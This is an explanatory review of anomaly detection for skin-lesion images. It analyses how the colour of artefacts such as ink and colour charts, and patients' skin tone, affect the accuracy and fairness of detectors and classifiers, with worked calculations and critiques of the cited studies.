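Some anomaly detectors for skin images treat ordinary moles as normal and other lesions as anomalies. Nunnari, Alam and Sonntag (2021), in *Anomaly detection for skin lesion images using replicator neural networks*, trained autoencoders and one-class detectors on images of moles from the 2019 ISIC challenge. The best detectors separated moles from everyday photographs with an AUROC of 1.00, but the AUROCs for separating moles from the challenge's seven other kinds of lesion, including melanoma, were between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than chance.

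The perfect score is less impressive because street scenes differ from skin images in colour as well as content. Nunnari and colleagues did not test how well colour alone would separate the two. Their result on other lesions was poor, but Lu and Xu had earlier reported a better one, an AUROC of 0.779, with a variational autoencoder trained on moles from the 2018 challenge.

Other detectors treat healthy skin as normal. Burgert, Dellen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Skin Lesion Images*, trained two of them on 250 photographs of healthy skin and tested them on conditions such as eczema, psoriasis and bruises. An autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.93, and SimpleNet, which scores the features of small areas, had an AUROC of 0.97.

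This study did not control for colour, and its normal and abnormal images came mostly from different sources. Of the 346 normal photographs, 335 came from ISIC or from a smartphone collection made in Bangladesh. Of the 190 abnormal ones, 179 came from a dermatology collection called SD-198 or from a Google image search. A rule that used only the source would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.942 − 0.032) / 2 = 0.96 on the whole dataset, by the formula from the section on skin-lesion datasets. The detectors were not given the source, but they could have reacted to differences in lighting, cameras or skin tone between the collections.

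The individual scores suggest that brightness and colour did affect the detectors. The autoencoder gave its highest scores to abnormal photographs with very dark shadows at the edges, and the shadows contributed so much to these scores that the disease had little effect. It also reconstructed some patients' skin in the wrong tone. SimpleNet scored bright red lesions particularly high. Both detectors gave low scores to scars and marks left by clothing, which, like the faint discs in the brain scans, have little contrast.

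Burgert and colleagues suggest that the training set may have contained too few poorly lit photographs. Adding healthy skin in deep shadow and retraining would test that explanation. To control for colour, a study would need healthy and diseased skin photographed with the same cameras and lighting. It should also include a comparison detector that scores each photograph only by how far its average colour is from that of the training images.

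## How the colour of an unseen artefact affects its detection

Some artefacts reach a classifier only after training, such as ink from a surgical marker that no hospital in the training data used. Most of the 40 detectors that Anthony and colleagues tested detected such an artefact more easily when its colour was similar to that of the region of interest (ROI), such as a skin lesion.

They named this the *Invisible Gorilla Effect* after a psychology experiment in which people counted the passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many did not notice a person in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene. Later research found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it looks like what they are tracking. The name is only an analogy, because a detector compares numbers and has no attention.

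### How the study compared colours

The researchers set aside all ISIC images with rulers, ink or colour charts. They trained classifiers on 25,266 of the remaining images to separate benign from malignant lesions, and kept 6,316 as familiar test images. Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation produced 25 classifiers for each of three network designs, ResNet18, VGG16 and ViT-B/32 (a transformer that processes an image as a series of patches).

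The unfamiliar test images contained a chart or ink. Of the 40 detectors, 17 were feature-based, 13 were confidence-based, 5 required training the classifier in a special way, and 5 were separate models. Many detectors have settings, such as which hidden layer supplies the features, and the study tried 3,795 in total.

To sort the artefacts by colour, the researchers outlined the lesions in a sample of 100 images and found an average red, green and blue value of (176, 116, 77), a medium brown. They then calculated the distance of each artefact colour (*R*, *G*, *B*) from this average:

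*d* = √( (*R* − 176)² + (*G* − 116)² + (*B* − 77)² )

The average orange chart, for example, has the values (207, 123, 48). The differences are 31, 7 and −29, their squares add up to 1,851, and the distance is 43.0. For charts, the researchers called a colour "similar" if its distance was below 90.

| Chart colour | Distance from lesion colour | Group | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 43.0 | Similar | 207 |
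| Red | 81.3 | Similar | 321 |
| Yellow | 86.2 | Similar | 419 |
| Grey or white | 100.1 | Dissimilar | 92 |
| Black | 124.2 | Dissimilar | 5 |
| Green | 128.4 | Dissimilar | 185 |
| Blue | 129.7 | Dissimilar | 904 |

The value for blue is probably based on a misprint. The supplement by Anthony and colleagues gives the average blue chart as (65, 52, 57), a dark grey with more red than blue. The last two numbers are also the same as those for red. A typical blue would still be well above the cut-off.

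The table includes only charts that cover less than 10% of the image. Detectors found larger charts almost perfectly whatever their colour, so the effect applies to artefacts that are hard to detect.

The researchers classed red ink as similar, and purple, black and green inks as dissimilar. The number of images per colour was very uneven, with 22 for red, 1,481 for purple, 839 for black and 22 for green.

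### A large effect for ink and a small one for charts

With ResNet18, the AUROC of the feature-based detectors was on average 7.1 points (0.071) lower for dissimilar artefacts than for similar ones. For the confidence-based detectors, the average drop was 1.5 points. Anthony and colleagues conclude that feature-based detectors are more sensitive to an artefact's colour.

Both figures are averages over ink and charts. Averaging the individual detectors' scores separately for each artefact gives a different picture:

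| Network | Feature-based, ink | Feature-based, charts | Confidence-based, ink | Confidence-based, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| VGG16 | 15.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

With ResNet18, both families lost about two points on the charts. Nearly all the difference between the families therefore comes from the ink test, where the "similar" group has 22 photographs.

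The next table shows the AUROCs of some individual detectors with ResNet18. NuSA measures how much of an image's feature vector has no effect on the output of the classifier's final layer. ViM combines the classifier's output with the features from its last hidden layer.

| Detector | Red ink | Dissimilar ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (feature) | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
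| KNN (feature) | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| NuSA (feature) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.562 | 0.532 |
| Average of 17 feature-based | 0.746 | 0.625 | 0.822 | 0.801 |
| MCP (confidence) | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |
| ViM (confidence) | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.652 | 0.640 |
| Average of 13 confidence-based | 0.716 | 0.706 | 0.622 | 0.602 |

On dissimilar ink, the confidence-based detectors did better on average (0.706 against 0.625). On charts of either group, the feature-based detectors did better by about 20 points. A developer who chose a detector based on results for only one of these artefacts could therefore make the wrong choice for the other.

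For the Mahalanobis detector, the drop was 13 points on ink and 1 point on charts. The abstract by Anthony and colleagues reports an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. This is probably a relative increase, because the paper uses "pp" for percentage points elsewhere. In that case, the AUROC for black ink was about 0.770 / 1.315 = 0.585, or 18 points below the 0.770 for red. The abstract compares red with black alone, whereas the 13-point drop is between red and all three dissimilar inks.

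Purple and black account for about 98% of the images with a single ink colour. If clinics use the same markers, the Mahalanobis detector's score of 0.636 is a better guide to its performance on ink than its score of 0.770 for red.

Averaged over ink and charts, performance dropped for 37 of the 40 detectors. Detectors that were better at finding similar artefacts tended to have larger drops, though the correlation was weak. Some correlation is expected, because a detector that already performs close to chance has little room to drop.

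### The diffusion exception

DDPM-MSE was the only detector that showed no drop in any of the three ISIC tests (ink, charts and artificially recoloured charts). It detected the dissimilar ink and charts about two points better than the similar ones. DDPM-MSE adds noise to the new image, reconstructs the image with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images), and uses the reconstruction error as its score.

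The study does not explain this exception, but the way the score is calculated may. Suppose the network replaces a mark with the light skin colour from the earlier colour-correction example, (200, 160, 120). A black mark of (66, 61, 60) then produces a squared error of 31,357 per pixel. A mark in the average lesion colour produces 4,361, about a seventh as much. A score based on pixel differences should therefore be higher for marks that contrast more with the skin.

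DDPM-MSE is not an obvious replacement for the other detectors. Its AUROC was 0.709 for dissimilar ink and 0.769 for dissimilar charts, while the Mahalanobis detector reached 0.954 on those charts. DDPM-MSE also took 4.8 seconds per image, compared with about 0.012 seconds for the Mahalanobis detector.

### Missed ink and wrong diagnoses

Detecting artefacts matters because a classifier can be less accurate on images that contain them. Anthony and colleagues report that ResNet18's accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink than on familiar images, and 9 points lower on images with black ink. In their slides, they report an overall accuracy of 90.8% on familiar images and 74.3% on out-of-distribution images.

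The ink may not have caused the whole loss. Doctors mark lesions that they intend to examine or remove, and these may be harder to diagnose even without ink. The researchers did not erase the ink and classify the same lesions again, so their results cannot separate the two causes. A warning would still have been useful because the diagnosis was less reliable.

These results are also relevant to the dispute about whether a detector should react to a changed appearance. A detector could reasonably give dissimilar inks low scores if the classifier handled them well. Across ink colours, the classifier's loss of accuracy was only weakly correlated with the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC (*r* = 0.39), so the inks with the most errors were not reliably the ones it detected best.

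### Changing only the colour

Charts of different colours might also differ in size, position or the kind of patient they appear with. To isolate the effect of colour, Anthony and colleagues made counterfactual images in which they turned the red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the blue, green, black and grey charts the average lesion colour.

The recolouring shifts every pixel of a chart by the same amount, which preserves its texture. To turn the average orange of (207, 123, 48) into the average black of (66, 61, 60), the program subtracts 141 from red and 62 from green, and adds 12 to blue. An orange pixel of (210, 120, 50) becomes (69, 58, 62).

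This swap is a good test because it reverses the original groups. If the blue charts had been harder to detect because of their position, for example, they should have remained harder to detect after they became brown. All 30 feature-based and confidence-based detectors scored higher on the lesion-coloured charts than on the black ones, by an average of 3.7 points for the feature-based detectors and 4.2 for the confidence-based ones. A chart's colour can therefore affect both families of detector, and the confidence-based detectors were no less sensitive to it on this test.

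The differences are larger than for the real charts, perhaps because the two recoloured groups differ more in colour. One matches the average lesion colour exactly and the other is black, while the real groups include colours just above and below the cut-off. The researchers chose black because black charts had the lowest detection scores among the real charts, but only five of the small charts were black.

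The editing itself also seems to have affected some detectors. Residual, a feature-based detector, had an AUROC of about 0.93 on both groups of real charts, but 0.70 and 0.67 on the recoloured ones. The two recoloured groups went through the same editing, so comparing them with each other is safer than comparing them with the real charts.

### Darkening the heart

In skin photographs, it is hard to tell whether the colour of the lesion or of the whole picture matters. Red, orange and yellow charts are closer than blue, green or black ones to the average lesion colour, but also to light skin. An experiment with chest X-rays comes nearer to separating the two effects.

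The researchers trained ResNet18 classifiers to distinguish patients with an enlarged heart from those with no findings, using 5,213 CheXpert X-rays without pacemakers or other support devices. The heart is the region of interest and appears bright. They added a square covering 1% of the image at a random position in each of 1,282 test images and varied its brightness from −3 (dark) to +3 (bright). The Mahalanobis detector found bright squares more easily, and its AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% as the squares went from bright to dark.

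They made a second version of the dataset in which they scaled the brightness of the heart's pixels by one third, so that the heart became dark but kept its texture. They smoothed the edges of the altered area and trained new classifiers on these images. This reversed the preference, and the detector now found dark squares more easily. Its AUROC fell by an average of 4.28% as the squares went from dark to bright.

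This is the most direct evidence that the ROI's appearance matters, because both versions had the same patients, diagnoses and added squares. However, darkening the heart also changes the range of brightness in the whole image, so the experiment does not isolate the ROI completely. A further control could darken an equally large area unrelated to the diagnosis. If the preference did not reverse, that would support the explanation based on the ROI. The published experiment also used only one detector and artificial squares.

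### Why a large change can receive a low score

Anthony and colleagues propose an explanation based on how feature-based detectors measure distance. The Mahalanobis detector first calculates the average features of each class and the *covariance matrix*, a table that records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance of a new image from class *c* is

*D<sub>c</sub>*² = (*z* − *μ<sub>c</sub>*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*z* − *μ<sub>c</sub>*)

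where *z* is the image's list of features, *μ<sub>c</sub>* is the average list for the class, and Σ is the covariance matrix. The T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class as its score.

The formula becomes easier to read with *principal components*. These are directions in feature space, sorted by how much the training images vary along them. Measured along these directions, the distance is a simple sum:

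*D*² = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *t<sub>k</sub>*² / *λ<sub>k</sub>*

Here *t<sub>k</sub>* is the image's shift from the class average along direction *k*, and *λ<sub>k</sub>* is the variance of the training images in that direction. For a familiar image, each direction contributes about 1 on average.

In a toy example, black ink shifts an image by 10 in a direction where the variance is 25, and red ink shifts it by 3 in a direction where the variance is 1.

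| Artefact | Shift | Training variance | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black ink | 10 | 25 | 10² / 25 = 4 |
| Red ink | 3 | 1 | 3² / 1 = 9 |

The black ink changes the features more than three times as much as the red ink but gets less than half the score, because its shift is only two standard deviations of the normal variation, while the red ink's is three. If the detector flags contributions above 6, it detects the red ink and misses the black.

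Dividing by the variance is usually sensible. Lesions may vary greatly in darkness, for instance, and a detector should not flag every dark mole. But an unfamiliar object can also differ mainly in darkness, and the detector may then miss it.

To test this explanation, the researchers took the features from an early layer of ResNet18 and calculated the principal components of the training images. For each component, they measured how well an artefact's position along it separated red ink from dissimilar ink:

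*I<sub>k</sub>* = max(AUROC*<sub>k</sub>*, 1 − AUROC*<sub>k</sub>*)

This is 0.5 if the component does not separate the two groups, and 1 if it separates them perfectly in either direction. The rank correlation between *I<sub>k</sub>* and the variance of each component was 0.47, so components with a high variance tended to be more sensitive to the colour of the ink.

The correlation supports only part of the explanation. It shows where the inks differ, but *I<sub>k</sub>* does not measure which ink lies further from the familiar images. The correlation could have been the same if red ink had moved along the high-variance directions and black ink along the others. Subspace projection, a correction described in a later section, provides more direct support. It removes the most colour-sensitive directions, and this reduced the gap for several feature-based detectors.

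A similar explanation may apply to KNN, although KNN does not divide by the variance. An image can move far in a direction where the training images are widely spread and still be close to one of them.

This explanation does not cover every detector. Among the separate models, Deep SVDD and Foreign Patch Interpolation also did worse on dissimilar artefacts. Deep SVDD is a one-class detector with its own network, and Foreign Patch Interpolation learns to find patches pasted in from other images. Neither uses the classifier's features or learns a diagnosis, so what a classifier has learned about lesions cannot explain their results. The colours that are common or variable in the training images may be part of the cause.

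Dark hair and dark corners in the training images may also lead a detector to give black ink a low anomaly score, whatever the colour of the lesions. The researchers list rulers, ink and charts as the artefacts they excluded from training, so hair and dark corners probably remained, and dark corners are common in ISIC images. Retraining without hair and dark corners would show how much they contribute, but they cannot explain the reversal in the X-ray experiment.

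### How reliable are the ink results?

The largest colour effects depend on the 22 images with red ink. For the Mahalanobis detector, the difference between red and green ink was statistically significant (*p* = 3.28 × 10<sup>−6</sup>), but the test compared results across 25 trained classifiers, which all processed the same 22 red and 22 green images. The small *p*-value therefore shows that the result is stable when the classifier is retrained, but not that it would hold for another 22 photographs with red ink.

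A standard approximation puts the 95% range for an AUROC of 0.77 on 22 unusual images at about 0.65 to 0.89. The Mahalanobis detector's 0.636 for dissimilar ink is just outside this range. The range would be wider if several of the 22 images came from the same patient or clinic. The researchers also made no counterfactuals for ink, so the red-ink photographs may differ from the others in more than colour. Recolouring purple lines red and red lines purple would be a useful next step.

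All the scores are optimistic because, for each type of artefact, the study reports the setting with the highest average AUROC on the test images of that artefact. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, could use any of 66 layers in ResNet18, and the best layer for red ink may not be the best for black ink. A clinic has to choose a single setting before it knows which artefacts will appear.

This procedure could also exaggerate the difference between colours. Scores on a small set of images vary more by chance, so the best of many settings is more likely to have scored well by chance on the 22 red-ink images than on the 2,342 others. The number of settings cannot fully explain the difference, though, because WeiPer, a confidence-based detector, had 324 settings with ResNet18 and lost less than one point on ink.

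The effect of colour also depends on which layer of the network the detector uses. The supplement by Anthony and colleagues gives the Mahalanobis detector's results for every layer of ResNet18. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black ink in most layers, but no easier in some. A developer who tests only one layer could therefore miss the effect, or find it in a layer that the finished product does not use.

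The definition of similarity is also open to question. The cut-off of 90 for charts falls between yellow at 86.2 and grey at 100.1, and the study used a different cut-off for each benchmark. It compared every artefact with the average lesion, although some lesions are nearly black and others pink. If detection depends on similarity to the lesion, black ink should be easier to detect beside a very dark lesion. Comparing each artefact with the lesion in the same photograph would test this.

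The researchers assumed that the classifiers relied on the lesion, and supported this with heatmaps from seven methods. The supplement shows these heatmaps for three images and one network design. This evidence is limited, since networks can predict the diagnosis fairly well from the surrounding skin alone.

### A contradiction in the metal-nut test

The study also included photographs of industrial products from the MVTec collection, with ink as a new defect. On pills, red was the similar colour and yellow the dissimilar one. Most detectors did better on the similar ink, but only 12 images had red ink and only 6 had yellow.

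The published supplement is inconsistent about whether blue or black ink is similar in colour to metal nuts. The average nut has a colour of (77, 86, 83). A table of ink colours gives blue a distance of 40.9 and black a distance of 45.1, so under the cut-off of 42, blue is similar and black is dissimilar. The captions of the results reverse these labels. The preprint by Anthony and colleagues contains the same table.

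The table may disagree with the captions because two of its labels were swapped. It lists "blue" ink as (57, 59, 59), a neutral dark grey, and "black" ink as (49, 53, 68), which is slightly blue. If the captions are wrong instead, the metal-nut results are evidence against the effect.

Some detectors performed very differently on the two ink colours on the metal nuts. With ResNet18, KNN had an AUROC of 0.710 on the ink that the captions call similar and 0.369 on the other. But each colour appears in only eight images, and their colour distances differ by about 4, compared with more than 80 for the orange and black charts. Until someone checks the labels against the photographs, the metal nuts should not count as evidence for either side.

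No independent group appears to have replicated the study yet. The researchers left out foundation models because the public test images may have been in their pretraining data, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in such models. The effect is not confined to convolutional networks, since it also appeared in a transformer.

### Why familiar cues can still hide strange images

The Invisible Gorilla Effect seems to imply that resemblance makes an image easier to detect. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a cue from the training data can make a strange image look normal, because the two findings concern different kinds of resemblance.

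In the earlier experiments, the cue appeared in the training data, so the classifier had learned a response to it. Anthony and colleagues trained their classifiers without red or blue charts, and the two kinds of chart differed only in how close their colour was to that of the lesions.

Under the Mahalanobis formula, a chart's effect on the score depends heavily on the training set. Suppose a chart shifts one feature by 4, and that feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 among benign images without charts. If the training set contains no charts, the chart adds 4² / 1 = 16 to the score, which is very unusual.

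If 46.5% of the benign training images contain a chart, as in the ISIC data of Nauta and colleagues, the average of the feature rises to 0.465 × 4 = 1.86, and its variance to 1 + 4² × 0.465 × 0.535 = 4.98. The same chart then adds only (4 − 1.86)² / 4.98 = 0.92, about as much as an ordinary image. The feature no longer distinguishes a chart from normal variation, so the detector can detect a strange lesion beside a chart only if the lesion stands out in some other way.

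A new artefact can also raise the classifier's confidence. A red mark could in principle raise its confidence in "malignant" and also shift the features in a direction that the Mahalanobis detector weights heavily. The MCP detector would then miss an image that the Mahalanobis detector flags.

The study did not test how the two effects combine, because all its ISIC classifiers were trained on images without charts. One could test this by training one classifier on images with blue charts beside benign lesions and another on images without charts, then giving both classifiers images of unfamiliar skin conditions beside blue, orange and grey charts. Comparing the classifiers would measure the effect of learning the cue, and comparing the chart colours would show whether learning the blue chart also makes images with charts of other colours harder to detect.

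## Skin tone as a background colour

The tone of the skin around a lesion is also a background colour. Cropping can remove ink but not the effect of skin tone, because the tone changes how the lesion itself looks. Errors linked to skin tone repeatedly affect the same group of patients, whereas ink can appear beside anyone's lesion. Reimers and colleagues found that many classifier outputs depend on skin colour, so this dependence raises a question of fairness as well as accuracy.

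### Measuring skin tone in a photograph

Most public collections do not record skin tone, so researchers estimate it from the pixels. A program converts the red, green and blue values to CIELAB, a colour system that, as *Investigation on the influence of the skin tone on hyperspectral imaging* explains, separates lightness (L*) from a red–green axis (a*) and a yellow–blue axis (b*). It then calculates the *individual typology angle* (ITA) in degrees:

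ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A higher angle means lighter skin. With L* = 65 and b* = 15, the fraction is 15/15 = 1 and the angle is 45°. With L* = 45 and b* = 18, the fraction is −5/18 and the angle is about −16°.

Researchers often convert the angle to a *Fitzpatrick type*, on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, where type 1 (or I) is the lightest. *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) sets the boundaries between types at 55°, 41°, 28°, 19° and 10°. The invented values below show how easily a photograph can cross these boundaries.

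| What the program measures | L* | b* | ITA | Estimated type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 65 | 15 | 45° | 2 |
| The same skin in a yellower light | 65 | 25 | 31° | 3 |
| The same skin, with a third of the pixels from a lesion (L* = 41) | 57 | 15 | 25° | 4 |
| The same skin in a darker photograph | 55 | 15 | 18° | 5 |
| Dark skin | 45 | 18 | −16° | 6 |

Colour constancy does not solve this problem, because it can also remove the skin's own colour.

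Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei digitally removed hair from each image, took eight small squares from around its edges and used the lightest one, to keep lesions and shadows out of the estimate. They checked the method on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of clinical photographs with skin types labelled by people. The estimate was within one type of the human label for 60.61% of images, compared with 53.30% for an earlier method that outlined the healthy skin. Random guessing would be within one type for between a third and a half of the images, depending on their types. On the ISIC images, the method classified an implausibly large number of patients as having type 6 skin, probably because dark lighting made their skin appear darker.

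Even a perfect ITA measurement would not give the Fitzpatrick type, which describes how skin reacts to the sun. According to *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, the original 1975 scale had four types, based on people's own reports of how easily they burned and tanned. Types V and VI, added later, are based on pigmentation or ethnic origin instead. *Epidermal and dermal hydration in relation to skin color parameters* reports a correlation of −0.756 between the questionnaire score and measured ITA, so each accounts for only about 57% of the variation in the other.

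*Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) compared several ways of estimating the individual typology angle (ITA), a measure of skin tone, and found that they led to different fairness results for the same classifier.

### Do classifiers perform worse on darker skin?

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) collected 656 photographs of biopsied lesions at Stanford. They had two dermatologists confirm each patient's Fitzpatrick type from the medical records and images, instead of estimating tone from pixels. The collection, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), includes 208 images of types I–II and 207 of types V–VI. The researchers matched these two groups by age, sex, date and, where possible, exact diagnosis.

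They tested three existing classifiers and the combined votes of three dermatologists. Each cell gives the result for types I–II, then for types V–VI. Sensitivity and specificity are for all diseases.

| | AUROC, all diseases | AUROC, common diseases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 41% / 12% | 75% / 89% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 69% / 23% | 38% / 68% |
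| HAM 10000 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 2% / 6% | 99% / 99% |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 84% / 40% | 60% / 79% |

ModelDerm and DeepDerm missed a much larger share of cancers on dark skin than on light skin, and the differences were statistically significant. Both also correctly classified more of the benign lesions on dark skin as benign. They must have given lower cancer scores to lesions on dark skin in general, much as surgical ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas. A separate threshold for darker skin could catch some of the missed cancers, but it would not raise the lower AUROC.

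Skin tone may not explain the whole gap, because the matching was imperfect. When the researchers could not find the same cancer on light skin, they accepted a related one. As a result, 32 of the 48 cancers on dark skin were uncommon diseases, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. When only common diseases were counted, the gap in AUROC disappeared for ModelDerm and the dermatologists but remained for the other two classifiers. That comparison includes only 16 cancers on dark skin, too few to determine how much of the gap is due to skin tone.

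Rulers and pen marks are a less likely explanation. DeepDerm did worse on images with either, but they were less common in the photographs of dark skin.

More recent studies also find differences, though not always in the same direction. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports an average AUROC 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) reports that the diagnostic accuracy of SkinGPT-4, a model that describes skin photographs in words, differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin. A single dermatologist judged the model's answers.

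Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tested three foundation models and a network trained on skin cancer. They trained a simple classifier on each network's features without changing the network itself. On the DDI dataset, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst of three skin tone groups. The skin cancer network did worst on the lightest skin, and DINOv3, a model trained on everyday images, did worst on the darkest.

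These gaps are hard to distinguish from chance. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and because the gap is measured from the best group to the worst, random variation makes it positive on average even if the groups don't differ. If the true balanced accuracy were 0.65 in every group, the average gap would still be roughly 0.11. Kunwor and colleagues call the test underpowered.

They found a much larger effect from unfamiliar diseases. The cancer network's balanced accuracy was 0.62 on the kinds of lesion it was trained on but 0.21 on SCIN, a collection made up mostly of rashes, infections and other non-tumour conditions. For DermLIP, a dermatology foundation model, the figures were 0.52 and 0.36. The tasks had different categories, so these drops are not directly comparable with the gap between skin tones, but they support the suspicion that rare diseases caused some of the gap in the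 original DDI study.

General-purpose models are harder to judge. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini on 78 SCIN cases. Only about 18 of the patients reported type V or VI skin, too few for a reliable comparison across skin tones. The models' self-reported confidence was poorly calibrated, so a clinic could not rely on it to decide which cases to send to a doctor.

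### Unlearning skin tone or adding darker skin

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had used adversarial methods against ink and rulers, and they applied the same methods to skin tone. They first trained networks on tumour images of skin types 1 and 2 from Fitzpatrick17k. The ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.872 on types 3 and 4 and 0.835 on types 5 and 6. The hybrid method raised these scores to 0.883 and 0.853, which narrowed the gap from 0.037 to 0.030. Since the training images covered only the two lightest types, the network could unlearn only the difference between those two.

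They then trained networks on ISIC images, using the automatic skin-type labels as the information to unlearn. Turning a Blind Eye, which uses a confusion loss, improved the AUROC on all five outside test sets. The AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.809 on Asan, whose patients are mostly Korean, and from 0.616 to 0.707 on the clinical photographs of the Interactive Atlas. Learning Not to Learn lowered it on three of the five sets.

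The improvement does not prove that the network had relied on skin tone, because the labels partly recorded lighting and the network may have unlearned dark photographs instead. In the same researchers' earlier experiment, unlearning the camera raised the Asan score even more. The outside test sets also had no skin-tone labels, so the researchers could not compare results for light and dark skin.

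Daneshjou and colleagues had more success with additional training images. They trained DeepDerm and the HAM 10000 classifier further on 60% of the DDI images, used 20% to choose the final version and tested on the remaining 20%, repeating this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm then had an AUROC of 0.72 on types I–II and 0.74 on types V–VI, and the HAM 10000 classifier had 0.74 and 0.77. Each test set contained only about ten cancers on dark skin, and all the images came from one hospital group. The extra images also included uncommon diseases that were new to the networks, so more varied skin tones may not be the only reason the gap closed.

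Three robust training methods, including GroupDRO, did not reduce DeepDerm's gap, but the researchers grouped the training images by source and diagnosis, not by skin tone. If every source contained few dark-skinned patients, these methods had little to rebalance.

### Refusing a result or missing a disease

For patients with darker skin, an anomaly detector can flag an ordinary mole because of the skin around it, so the patient gets no result from the classifier. It can also give a diseased or unfamiliar lesion a low anomaly score, so the image passes as normal.

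Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, tested detectors across skin tones. They trained a classifier on the 2019 ISIC images, leaving out two conditions, dermatofibroma (a firm, harmless lump) and vascular lesions. The detectors then had to flag images of these conditions and photographs from SD-198, which were taken with ordinary cameras and phones. The researchers divided these unfamiliar images by ITA and counted values up to 28° as dark, which corresponds to types 4 to 6 on the scale above.

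Their own method, *subset scanning*, compares each network unit's response to an image with its responses to training images, then searches for the group of units that deviates most. The version in the table slightly alters each image first and combines all the layers they examined. Each cell gives the AUROC for light skin, then for dark skin.

| Detector | Dermatofibroma (171 light, 10 dark) | Vascular lesions (185 light, 9 dark) | SD-198 (986 light, 326 dark) |
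|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 0.810 / 0.749 | 0.721 / 0.770 | 0.758 / 0.732 |
| ODIN | 0.716 / 0.863 | 0.640 / 0.894 | 0.762 / 0.721 |
| Subset scanning | 0.451 / 0.562 | 0.384 / 0.787 | 0.893 / 0.923 |

The detectors found unfamiliar images most easily on dark skin in 13 of 18 comparisons (six detector variants on three test sets). Ten of those 13 comparisons used the nine or ten dark-skin images of the two unfamiliar conditions. On the larger SD-198 set, dark skin had the highest score for three of the six variants, and scores for light and dark skin differed by at most about 4 points.

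Higher anomaly scores on dark skin can reflect skin tone rather than disease, which leads to false alarms. Suppose an unfamiliar disease adds 2 to the anomaly score, and dark skin adds 3 because few training images show it. A familiar mole then scores 0 on light skin and 3 on dark skin, while an unfamiliar disease scores 2 and 5. With a threshold of 1.5, the detector finds the disease on both kinds of skin, but it also flags every familiar mole on dark skin.

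Kim and colleagues suggest that their result may be due to the lack of dark skin in the training data, or to the diseases looking different on dark skin. False alarms for familiar lesions on dark skin would help to tell these explanations apart, but they did not report them. Their study therefore provides a little evidence about whether detectors miss unfamiliar diseases on dark skin, but none about whether they wrongly refuse patients with familiar ones.

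### Subgroup bias in chest X-rays

The closest measurement of such false alarms comes from X-rays and concerns demographic groups, not colour. In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) trained detectors only on X-rays without findings. They varied the share of each sex, age group or race in the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of images constant.

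They introduced the *subgroup AUROC* to compare groups. At each threshold, it combines the share of all diseased images that the detector flags with the share of one group's healthy images that it flags. It equals the probability that a random diseased image from the whole population scores higher than a random healthy image from that group. A low value for women therefore means that healthy women tend to receive high anomaly scores. It does not show whether the detector misses more disease in women.

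A group's score rose almost linearly with its share of the training data, with a correlation of 0.979 for sex, 0.971 for age and 0.682 for race. Switching from all-male to all-female training data raised the score for women by about 0.089 and lowered it for men by about 0.050. With equal shares, the score was still higher for men than for women in all three X-ray collections. For skin images, this suggests that adding images of darker skin to the training data should reduce false alarms, but that equal numbers may not be enough.

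Brain scans show a similar pattern for age. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, every detector was more likely to flag normal tissue in older people, although the more accurate detectors generally had less bias.

The evidence that models miss disease on darker skin is stronger for classifiers, which had low sensitivities on DDI, than for anomaly detectors. Detectors could plausibly make such errors by relying on redness. SimpleNet gave particularly high scores to bright red lesions in the study by Burgert and colleagues, and Daneshjou and colleagues note that redness is difficult to capture in photographs of dark skin. The same inflammation could then receive a lower anomaly score on a patient with darker skin, but this remains a hypothesis.

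### Should a model ignore skin tone?

The case for ignoring skin tone is that a model can otherwise rely on it instead of the lesion's appearance. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei cite annual melanoma rates of 1.0 per 100,000 among Black people and 23.5 among white people. If a classifier applied the full ratio of these rates, a lesion with a 50% probability of melanoma on a white patient would have a probability of only 1/(1 + 23.5), or 4%, on a Black patient. This might improve average accuracy, but the classifier would miss melanomas in Black patients, who already have lower survival from the disease (73% against 88%). The ratio may also be different among the lesions that doctors choose to photograph.

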